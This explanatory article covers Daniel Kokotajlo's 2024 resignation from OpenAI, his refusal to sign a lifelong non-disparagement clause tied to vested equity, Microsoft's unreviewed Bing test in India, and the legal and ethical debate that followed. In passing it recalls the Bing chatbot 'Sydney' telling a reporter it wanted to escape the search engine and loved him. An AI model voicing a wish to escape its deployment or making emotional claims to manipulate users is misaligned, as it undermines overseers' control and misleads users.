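# Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement

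## Who is Daniel Kokotajlo, and why did he leave OpenAI?

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 until April 2024. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, though he expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in equity.

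Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and OpenAI's stated goal is to build it. Governance research studies how people should oversee AI and how AI is likely to develop. Vested equity is a share in a company that an employee has earned through time worked and would normally keep after leaving. A confidentiality agreement bars someone from revealing a company's non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. Kokotajlo turned down the non-disparagement clause but still owed OpenAI confidentiality, which matters when judging how he explained his departure.

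### From 2050 to 2027

Before OpenAI, Kokotajlo worked at an AI safety organisation, where he predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. He joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. He shortened his estimate a great deal after seeing how quickly the technology was improving. By June 2024 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and he put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. These figures come from Kevin Roose's New York Times article of 4 June 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Roose did not explain how Kokotajlo reached them, and "might arrive in 2050" is less precise than a 50% chance by a given year, so the two AGI forecasts can only be compared roughly.

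The shift bears directly on the resignation. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can look at a company with weak safety habits and reckon that it has a quarter of a century to acquire better ones. Someone who thinks 2027 as likely as not has to judge the company more or less as it stands. (In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that his median estimate had moved into the 2030s, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.)

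In a statement on X on the day of Roose's article, he wrote that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that the company "never made this pivot". He was worried about more than accidents. He told TIME that such systems would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled them, and that a sane civilisation would hold off building them until it had a better idea of how to keep them safe.

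### The safety board and the Bing test in India

Roose spoke to Kokotajlo, who had helped organise an open letter, published the same day, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to raise concerns. Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving began with OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in it, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before their public release. According to Microsoft's submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review, which included assessing what it could do, before its first release or any downstream deployment. Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, had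 gone through them.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that such protocols existed but complained that they rarely seemed to slow anything down. That complaint is hard to assess on its own, because Roose's article gives no count of reviews or delays, and a board that seldom delays a launch may simply be reviewing models that aren't dangerous. Kokotajlo also described a more telling case, in which somebody skipped the review and nothing followed.

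Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. His central allegation, that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval, was based on what other people told him. The board found out from a series of reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and he said it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

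Bing's strange behaviour was already on public record. In February 2023 Roose had published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met the same behaviour months earlier. Microsoft explained at the time, in a statement to Semafor, that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

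When Roose asked about Kokotajlo's claim, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's October 2023 submission, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021, although a change of name could explain the difference.

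Microsoft then reversed itself. Within weeks of the article, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company had confirmed to the Times that it tested the early version of Bing in India without the safety board's approval. He quoted Roose's comment that such a public walkback is "very rare". Roose supposed that some people at Microsoft had not known about the bypass or had not wanted to admit it.

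Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) gives a later date for the reversal, reporting that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 only after the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. The earlier date is much better supported. Mowshowitz wrote nearly two years before the New Yorker investigation and quoted the reporter who had received the original denial, whereas the Madhyamam article summarizes another publication's work and may have confused two events.

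According to Madhyamam, the New Yorker's reporters found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If this account is right, Microsoft made the decision to skip the review, and OpenAI's share of the failure lies in how it handled the incident afterwards.

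The test came up again when Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank, she said the model posed no major risk in itself, but she was concerned about the precedent and wanted safety processes that the company knew people were following reliably. The same site lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023, but that claim would need a stronger source.

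The part of Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft disputed has therefore held up. The further claim, that nobody with the authority to act did anything once the safety board knew, rests on his word and Hilton's.

### "Pivot to safety" and the resignation email

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", meaning it should put more of its time and resources into guarding against AI's risks instead of pressing on with better models. Kokotajlo told Roose that Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed.

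Roose's article gives only one side of that conversation, and testing the claim would require knowing what OpenAI spent on safety before and after the conversation. Jan Leike came closer to providing that information when he resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase Fortune (2024) quoted in a report on the departures of several safety researchers. Leike was more senior than Kokotajlo and had a research budget to defend, and he came to much the same view of the company's priorities.

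Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, a month before Leike. He wrote in an email to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" once its models come close to matching people. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, adding that he was concerned the company was rushing ahead anyway and rationalising its actions.

OpenAI did not respond to these points individually. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told Roose that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said employees had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new safety and security committee and said it had begun training its next flagship model. In the remarks Roose printed, Held neither confirmed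 nor denied Kokotajlo's account of his talk with Altman.

### How specific were his reasons?

Kokotajlo's public explanation for leaving became more detailed over time. The earliest version is a single line on his page at LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, a short profile, quotes it, saying he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". In May 2024 he told Vox that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer. He said it slowly became clear to him and many colleagues that this would not happen, and he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The Times article in June was the first to include specific events.

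Later in 2024 he again gave his reasons in general terms, when he co-signed a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI opposed the bill. The Decoder quoted the signatories as writing that they had resigned because they lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". The mention of honesty was new, but otherwise he had made the same complaint from the start. His four accounts are consistent, and the later ones make no graver charge than the first.

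The lack of detail drew criticism on the day the open letter was published. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), from the technology newsletter Platformer, warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. It called the Bing test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted that Microsoft denied it. It also objected more broadly that people who sign such letters do not connect their alarm to their own companies' products and policy decisions, and say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

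The count is a little harsh, since the exchange with Altman is also a specific claim about a named person. The objection also relies on a denial that Microsoft withdrew within weeks. But the broader objection has force. One skipped review, of a model that by Campbell's account was not very dangerous, and one conversation that led nowhere do not show that a company will mishandle AGI. A reader could not have reached Kokotajlo's conclusion from the facts in Roose's article alone.

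Platformer suggested that the gap existed because the employees had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers, but he was still bound by his earlier confidentiality obligations. In a comment reprinted by thezvi, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the AI evaluation group METR, wrote that a confidentiality agreement covers any criticism based on something the critic observed inside the company. A non-disparagement clause therefore makes a difference only to criticism that draws on public information. If Barnes is right, Kokotajlo was still free to say what he thought of OpenAI and to argue from public facts, but he could not share most of the evidence behind his opinion.

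It is hard to say how much this excuses. The duty did not silence Kokotajlo completely, since he talked about a failure of an internal safety process and a private meeting with the chief executive. Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge the strength of his case, because he would have sounded much the same in June 2024 whether he had damning documents he could not show or only a strong general impression.

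Secrecy may not be the main explanation. Kokotajlo's job was forecasting, and the reason he gave for leaving was a forecast of how OpenAI would act, which no single document could have established. The evidence for such a forecast is a pattern of smaller decisions, such as whether anyone faces consequences for skipping a review, or whether safety gets more money after the chief executive agrees that it needs more. Kokotajlo described decisions of this kind to Roose. They are minor as accusations of misconduct but relevant to predicting how an institution will behave under pressure, although there are few of them and he could choose which ones to tell.

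Others who left around the same time gave similar reasons. Carroll Wainwright, who left OpenAI the week before he signed the open letter, wrote that his faith in the company's structure, in which a non-profit was supposed to hold a for-profit subsidiary to its mission, had "significantly waned" over six months. He reported no specific incident. Wainwright and Kokotajlo had been colleagues and signed the same letter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be. It still makes it less likely that Kokotajlo's loss of confidence was peculiar to him or resulted from his unusually short forecast for AGI.

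## What did OpenAI ask him to sign, and did he lose his equity?

OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign a general release, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and the stated penalty for refusing was the loss of equity he had already earned. He refused and believed the equity was gone. He probably kept it, because OpenAI renounced the penalty before the signing deadline.

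### How the exit papers worked

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the papers in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May 2024. Five days later, Vox published a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits rather than ordinary stock. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. A short clause in the paperwork they signed on joining gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested units. Employees seem to have given the clause little thought, since a general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims.

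The document OpenAI gave departing employees was much broader. Besides the waiver, it contained a confidentiality agreement, an arbitration clause, a non-solicitation clause (typically a ban on recruiting former colleagues) and a non-disparagement clause. Piper, who had seen it, reported that it forbade people to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Someone who had signed therefore couldn't explain their silence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

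Employees who signed got to keep equity that was already theirs. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in the tech industry, but that companies normally offer a bonus or some other positive compensation for signing. Employees who refused OpenAI's agreement stood to lose something they already had, rather than just miss out on a bonus.

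OpenAI also gave people little time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks. The representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book". Under the clause, the units lapsed only after 60 days, so the one-week deadline put more pressure on people than the clause required. It also left them little time to find a lawyer who might have pointed out the longer period.

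Vox did not name these employees, but one of them may well have been Kokotajlo. Patel said in the interview that Piper had published an exchange between Kokotajlo and an OpenAI representative, and Kokotajlo did not correct him. Kokotajlo's description of the papers also fits the leaked ones. He told Patel that the warning about losing equity was near the top and the promise not to criticise the company came a couple of pages later. He knew of friends who had signed on their last day without reading that far.

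### The threat to block sales

One former employee declined the first agreement and sought legal counsel. In the next set of papers, according to Vox, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

OpenAI's employees could sell their equity units only in tender offers, which are sales arranged by the company. They could not avoid this restriction by selling privately to an outsider. OpenAI warns on its website that unapproved transfers violate its restrictions and may invalidate the equity.

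Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own their units but could not turn them into money unless OpenAI distributed profits, listed its shares or relented. If a holder of units with a paper value of $1.7 million saw a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of ever selling them at that price, the units would be worth about $340,000 to that person, and less if the wait were long. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could thus make the equity conditional on a signature and still truthfully say that it had never taken any back.

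Vox reported that the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who took part in tender offers. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, though that clause would not have applied to Kokotajlo, who resigned.

Former employees already had worse terms for selling their equity than current ones. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI had held three rounds of equity sales, the latest between November 2023 and March 2024, and that former employees typically sold months after current ones. Kokotajlo resigned the month after the latest round ended. He could sell any equity he still held only if the company invited him to a future round.

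### What he stood to lose

The $1.7 million Kokotajlo expected to lose depended on OpenAI's valuation, which was $86 billion in a February 2024 employee share sale, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

He had earlier described the loss on LessWrong as a share of his family's wealth. A user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work might compensate him, and another user, who was considering a fundraiser to make up part of the loss, asked how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". Asked to clarify, he confirmed that he meant the family had given up $85 for every $15 it still had.

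If $1.7 million was 85% of the total, the family had $2 million with the equity (1.7 ÷ 0.85) and $0.3 million without it. He said "at least" 85%, so $0.3 million is the most they would have had left. At 90%, they would have had about $190,000. On the other reading of his comment, they would have had $2 million left after giving up $1.7 million, a loss of less than half. These figures are only illustrative, because both estimates are approximate and the units are counted at their paper value, which he could get only by selling them in a tender offer.

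### OpenAI's reversal in May 2024

Piper's first report, published on 17 May, cited Kokotajlo's public confirmation that he was giving up the equity. OpenAI did not answer her request for comment before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

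Altman apologised on X the next day, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about potential equity cancellation but said the company had never used it. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him if they were worried. A LessWrong user pointed out to Kokotajlo that the invitation did not mention people who had refused to sign.

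On 22 May Vox published the leaked documents, which made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to accept. The holding company's incorporation papers, which he had signed as chief executive on 10 April 2023, contained the 60-day clause and the powers over tender offers. When Piper checked the signature page to see who had set this up, she found three signatures, all Altman's. Business Insider also contrasted the signed papers with his claim.

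Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, and it matters what he meant by "this". As Vox described it, the clause in the incorporation papers required a general release and did not mention criticism of the company. Altman could have known that departing employees had to sign a release without knowing that his staff had added a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, or that they were emailing people about their equity. The head of a large company could plausibly not know those things. It is much less plausible that he did not know OpenAI could cancel vested equity, since he had signed the papers that gave it that power. Vox asked OpenAI whether his statements contradicted his signature, and the company did not answer.

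Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. That would have been around the time Kokotajlo left, although Kwon did not connect the two in the part Vox quoted. Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May.

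The following day, OpenAI told its former employees in a message that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Neither the message nor the accompanying statement, as reported, gave the number of people with mutual provisions, but Bloomberg described those released as a majority of past employees.

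The release from earlier non-disparagement promises did not affect Kokotajlo, because he had never made one. The important part for him was the company's assurance that it would not take away vested units, even from people who had never signed.

### Could he sell it?

OpenAI's promise not to cancel units didn't cover whether people who had refused to sign could sell them. Vox had earlier asked whether the company would exclude people from sales altogether. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. This addressed price and people who had joined competitors, but didn't answer Vox's question.

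A month later, on 24 June, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part equally in annual tender offers. In a document shared through its equity software, the company wrote that "all sellers (current and former service providers)" would have the same sales limit. Yet when a group of US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would give up the power to keep people out of tender offers, it replied only that it would not cancel vested equity.

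In practice, OpenAI did open the sales to former employees, with some limits. Fortune (2024) reported that each participant in the December 2024 tender offer could sell up to $10 million of vested stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank. Current employees had priority over former ones if holders offered more than SoftBank wanted. Sellers could offer only units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. Kokotajlo had joined in 2022, so any units he received at the start would have been old enough. A sale in August 2025 was open to current and former employees who had spent at least two years at the company, according to Fortune (2025). Kokotajlo told Patel that he had worked there for two years, which puts him close to that minimum.

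The headline of Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (July 2026) suggests that being eligible for one sale does not guarantee that a former employee can cash out. The article is about a different former OpenAI researcher, who held $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued.

### Did he forfeit it?

In her first report, Piper wrote that Kokotajlo "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum. OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The dates largely reconcile the two statements. Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and had 60 days to sign, so OpenAI could not have used the clause to cancel his units before the very end of May. Piper was describing a loss that he had accepted but that had not yet happened. On 23 May, before the deadline, OpenAI promised in writing not to cancel the units.

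Kokotajlo was therefore prepared to forfeit his equity, but he almost certainly did not lose it. His later remarks support this. He told Patel that he had taken a leap and that it "ended up working out better than I expected". In the same conversation he contrasted himself with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, who he believed had lost his equity. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing Kokotajlo on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that his refusal meant "risking giving up" millions of dollars, a more careful wording than that of the early reports.

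The claim that Kokotajlo kept his units rests mainly on OpenAI's written promise and on how he has talked about the outcome. It is hard to find a direct statement from him about whether he still holds them, and it remains unclear whether he has sold any.

### Was it legal?

The main legal argument against the exit papers is that employees got nothing new for signing them. Contract law generally enforces a promise only if the person who makes it receives something in return. Severance pay would count, but equity the employee has already earned arguably would not, because the employee already owns it.

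OpenAI could have replied that the units were conditional from the start, since employees had agreed on joining to sign a general release when they left. That reply depends on what "general release" means. In the ordinary sense, it means a waiver of legal claims, and OpenAI could insist on nothing more. If it meant any document the company drafted, employees could keep what they had earned only by accepting whatever terms OpenAI set. OpenAI's position might have been stronger if the employment contract had defined the term explicitly, or if the company had offered employees something new in return, such as a promise not to disparage them. The mutual agreements, which OpenAI left in force in May, were therefore probably the ones it had the best chance of enforcing.

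Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Her comment was more about industry practice than about whether the clause was void. OpenAI dropped the threat within a week of Piper's report, apparently before any court had considered it. The threat could work even if it was unenforceable, because an employee who challenged it had to risk their savings and perhaps sue a much richer opponent. An employee who won might still have been excluded from the next tender offer, which the company controlled under separate clauses.

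In the summer of 2024, anonymous whistleblowers raised a second legal challenge in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. In a letter dated 1 July, they urged the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce those rules against OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News reported that they objected, among other things, that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. On this argument, the clauses could be unlawful regardless of who owned the units or how much OpenAI paid people to sign.

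Senator Charles Grassley (2024) took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language, and he requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

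## Why did he refuse, and how good were the arguments for signing?

Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, although in April 2024 he had no particular criticism he wanted to publish. Most of the arguments for signing were weaker than they looked. The best was that he could have kept about $1.7 million and given it away. That argument fails only if his freedom to speak was likely to do more good than the money.

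### How he decided

Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong in the spring of 2024 that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He wasn't sure what he would want to say, and media attention scared him a bit. In a statement on X on 4 June, he added that he had told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and that the company had accepted this. The ethical objection would apply even to someone who planned to stay quiet, while the value of remaining free to criticize the company depends on how likely the person is to do so.

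In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said he had resigned "partly so I could speak more freely" about the industry. In 2024 he had given that as his reason for refusing to sign, not for leaving.

He gave his fullest account to Patel in April 2025. He and his wife discussed the papers for a while, talked to friends and got some legal advice, and they were not certain from the start that they would refuse. He said he was "so afraid during that whole process", more than he needed to be in retrospect. He mostly feared that he would accidentally break the law and that OpenAI would sue him. He did not know whether such clauses were standard practice. He expected a small news story and some praise from people who worked on AI safety, but he did not foresee that OpenAI's employees would push for a policy change.

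He also valued the money less because of his forecasts. He thought superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have once that was over. He said that after two years at OpenAI he had plenty of money, so the loss made basically no difference to his family's well-being. He had put the loss at 85% or more of the family's wealth, but a well-paid researcher can lose a lot of paper wealth without living any differently.

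The argument from forecasts is weaker. It undercuts the case for saving towards a distant retirement, but Kokotajlo could also have spent the money before the transformation, including on making it safer. The equity was also a claim on the profits of a company he expected to be near the centre of that transformation. If he was right about the timing and investors were not, the units might have been worth much more than their 2024 price.

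### "Just sign it anyway"

Kokotajlo told Patel that one of the "very powerful arguments" for signing was that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would never dare to sue him or touch his equity. He suspected that many of his former colleagues had reasoned this way.

The argument is fairly good for someone who wants to publish one blog post, because OpenAI would have looked terrible suing a former safety researcher over it. But the agreement let the company punish him without suing. According to a passage from Piper's first report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, a departing employee who signed could still lose all their vested equity for violating the document. If he had signed, he would have faced that threat for life, rather than settling the matter with one decision within 60 days.

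The risk of losing the equity would accumulate for someone who meant to criticize OpenAI regularly. Suppose a signer puts the chance of losing it at one in twenty for each serious criticism (an invented figure) and publishes ten of them. If the risks are independent, he has about a 40% chance of losing the equity. He might also soften or drop later criticisms to protect it, even if OpenAI did nothing.

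The plan also requires making a promise with the intention of breaking it. That would have weakened his criticism that OpenAI does not behave responsibly, and OpenAI could have pointed this out the first time he spoke. Kokotajlo was also afraid of accidentally breaking the law, so he would not have felt very free to speak if he had to breach a contract each time.

### Keep the money and give it away

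A LessWrong commenter asked whether Kokotajlo's ability to speak more freely was worth more than the good he could have done by donating the equity. Kokotajlo had written that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year (a round figure for illustration), $1.7 million would pay for eight and a half years of research, before tax and assuming OpenAI let him sell his equity. Few individual critics of a company can be confident of doing more good than that. The comparison assumes he would have given all the money away, which the commenter offered only as a premise.

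Another commenter replied that the refusal was clearly worth it because it kept jobs open to him. The commenter argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading roles in AI safety, especially in policy. Kokotajlo had a decent chance of holding such a role, the commenter said, and the field lacked people like him more than it lacked money.

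Refusing also gave people a reason to trust Kokotajlo, which a donation could not have done. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo, told Patel that people find it hard to trust anyone in AI because they all have so much money at stake. He called Kokotajlo's attempt to sacrifice millions an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". In April 2024, though, Kokotajlo could not count on many people noticing, because he expected only a small news story.

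Kokotajlo's decision should be judged on what he knew at the time. OpenAI later released most former employees from their promises, which probably did more good than a $1.7 million donation would have, and he almost certainly kept his units as well, but he foresaw neither. The case for refusing depended on whether he was likely to have important things to say in public. Signing and giving the money away might well have been the better choice for most people leaving OpenAI, but keeping the freedom to speak was a reasonable bet for a forecaster who thought the company was heading for disaster within a few years.

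### Should signing rule people out?

One commenter strongly disagreed with the claim that signatories should not lead AI safety organisations, as it applied to confidentiality agreements. He had signed about three of these with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He wrote that they leave people free to discuss anything they learned some other way. He thought non-disparagement agreements were far more problematic, and that signing a secret one should probably disqualify someone from any role where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

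The first commenter accepted that agreements differ greatly in scope, but thought confidentiality could still do harm, because people who are unsure what a broad agreement covers tend to share almost nothing about the company. He suggested that people publicly list the agreements they have signed and their rough scope, and another participant added the one he had signed to his profile. A sceptic replied that everyone has duties to keep secrets, and that the most important ones are often unwritten.

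In a related thread, a commenter argued that the promise would not much constrain people in most policy and safety jobs, since few of those jobs involve commenting publicly on AI companies. Someone replied that "disparagement" could cover much ordinary work, such as being the first author of an evaluation in which OpenAI's model did worse than its competitors'. A person in that position could not disclose that she had promised to say nothing bad about the company to keep her OpenAI equity, though she could disclose that she held the equity.

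The narrower rule, which would exclude only people who had signed secret non-disparagement agreements, is better, because a ban on everyone who had signed a confidentiality agreement would have excluded Kokotajlo himself. But even the narrower rule was hard to apply in the spring of 2024, because the agreements were secret. An employer could only ask candidates whether they had signed one and draw conclusions from an evasive answer.

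### Are such clauses normal, and do they explain the silence?

Austin and Linch, who work at the grantmakers Manifund and EA Funds, debated the agreements in a podcast recorded on 22 May 2024, before OpenAI released anyone from them. Austin thought critics were exaggerating the problem. He said such clauses are roughly normal in Silicon Valley and exist mainly to prevent ugly fights in the press after someone leaves. He gave the example of Wave, a mobile payments company in Africa, where departing employees also sign one. He added that executives often tick a box on a contract template without much thought, as he had done himself.

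Linch agreed that confidentiality agreements are common and that non-disparagement agreements are somewhat common, but a lifelong promise enforced with equity that people already owned seemed very unusual to him. He conceded that he couldn't be sure, since nobody could count the companies that kept such agreements secret.

They disagreed more sharply about the clause's effect. Austin believed that people who had left OpenAI with something important to say would say it despite the contract, and that most kept quiet out of kindness or because they saw nothing worth raising. Linch replied that a penalty will silence people who are undecided about speaking. That matters most when no single piece of evidence is conclusive and each person has seen only part of what happened, because the public can't put the parts together.

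Linch also said he would be more reassured about OpenAI if former employees still said little once they felt safe. Early evidence came on 4 June, less than two weeks after the company released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause, when seven former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed the open letter on the right to raise concerns. Two of the seven signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared something other than the clause or because the release didn't cover them.

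Kokotajlo's own case gives Austin some support. Although he had made no promise when he left, he still hesitated to speak because he was unsure what to say and nervous of the press. The friends who signed without reading as far as the clause can't have kept quiet because of it until they learned what they had signed. So the clause was one of several causes of silence. But Austin's argument was about the typical leaver, who may never want to criticise a former employer, and it gave Kokotajlo little reason to sign because he already thought he might.

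### Was the threat an obvious bluff?

Patel suggested to Kokotajlo that in retrospect the threat looked like an obvious bluff, because OpenAI would have to back down as soon as a journalist heard about it.

If it had been obvious that OpenAI was bluffing and would never dare to take his equity, Kokotajlo would have had a reason to refuse, since refusing would have cost him nothing. He would also have had no need to follow the advice to sign and criticise the company anyway. His refusal would, however, deserve less credit than it gets.

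The evidence Kokotajlo had in April 2024 suggested that OpenAI would carry out its threat to take back his equity. He said that both the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear he would lose his units after 60 days. As far as Patel could tell, nobody had refused to sign before. A month later, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even in April, that would have been weak evidence that Kokotajlo would keep his, because OpenAI would never have had to carry out the threat if everyone before him had signed.

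A lawyer could have told him that the clause might not stand up in court, but not whether OpenAI would give way without a fight. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that he "gambled the money" at a time when the law offered scant protection, which describes the decision well. He could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI was bluffing, but to be confident of it he would have had to predict the press coverage and the anger of OpenAI's staff.

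### Should donors repay people who refuse?

simeon_c proposed on LessWrong that donors compensate Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others to refuse. Another user thought the money would do more good in a lawsuit. A court ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would protect every former employee, whereas compensating Kokotajlo would leave OpenAI with the equity it had taken. The user who had been considering a fundraiser came to think a legal defence was a slightly better use of funds, though he thought both were worth paying for.

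A lawsuit would have been slow, however, and somebody would first have had to refuse to sign and risk the money. Repayment by donors could have reduced that risk, but only if they had promised it in advance, because someone with 60 days to decide whether to give up most of their savings can't rely on a collection that strangers may organise afterwards. OpenAI's promise not to cancel any units made both a lawsuit and repayment largely unnecessary for Kokotajlo, who had in any case told people not to worry about his family.

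### Aschenbrenner, Coxon and the researchers fired in 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most similar choice, shortly before Kokotajlo did. OpenAI said it had fired him from its superalignment team for leaking information, while he said it was for sharing a memo with the board about the company's poor security. Kokotajlo believed that Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year and so had no vested equity. OpenAI offered to let his equity vest if he signed, and he refused. Because the company was offering him something he did not yet own, its legal position was much stronger than it was with Kokotajlo. This probably also meant that Aschenbrenner really lost the money, which he said was close to a million dollars. Patel did not know whether he ever got it back.

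Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he left after four months and that his equity would have vested after six. He lost this unearned pay by leaving, whatever he signed or said, and Axios mentions no demand for his silence. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and Alexander made much the same point about Kokotajlo. Coxon still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds equity in OpenAI, where he used to work.

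The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 concerns confidentiality, the duty that Kokotajlo accepted. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

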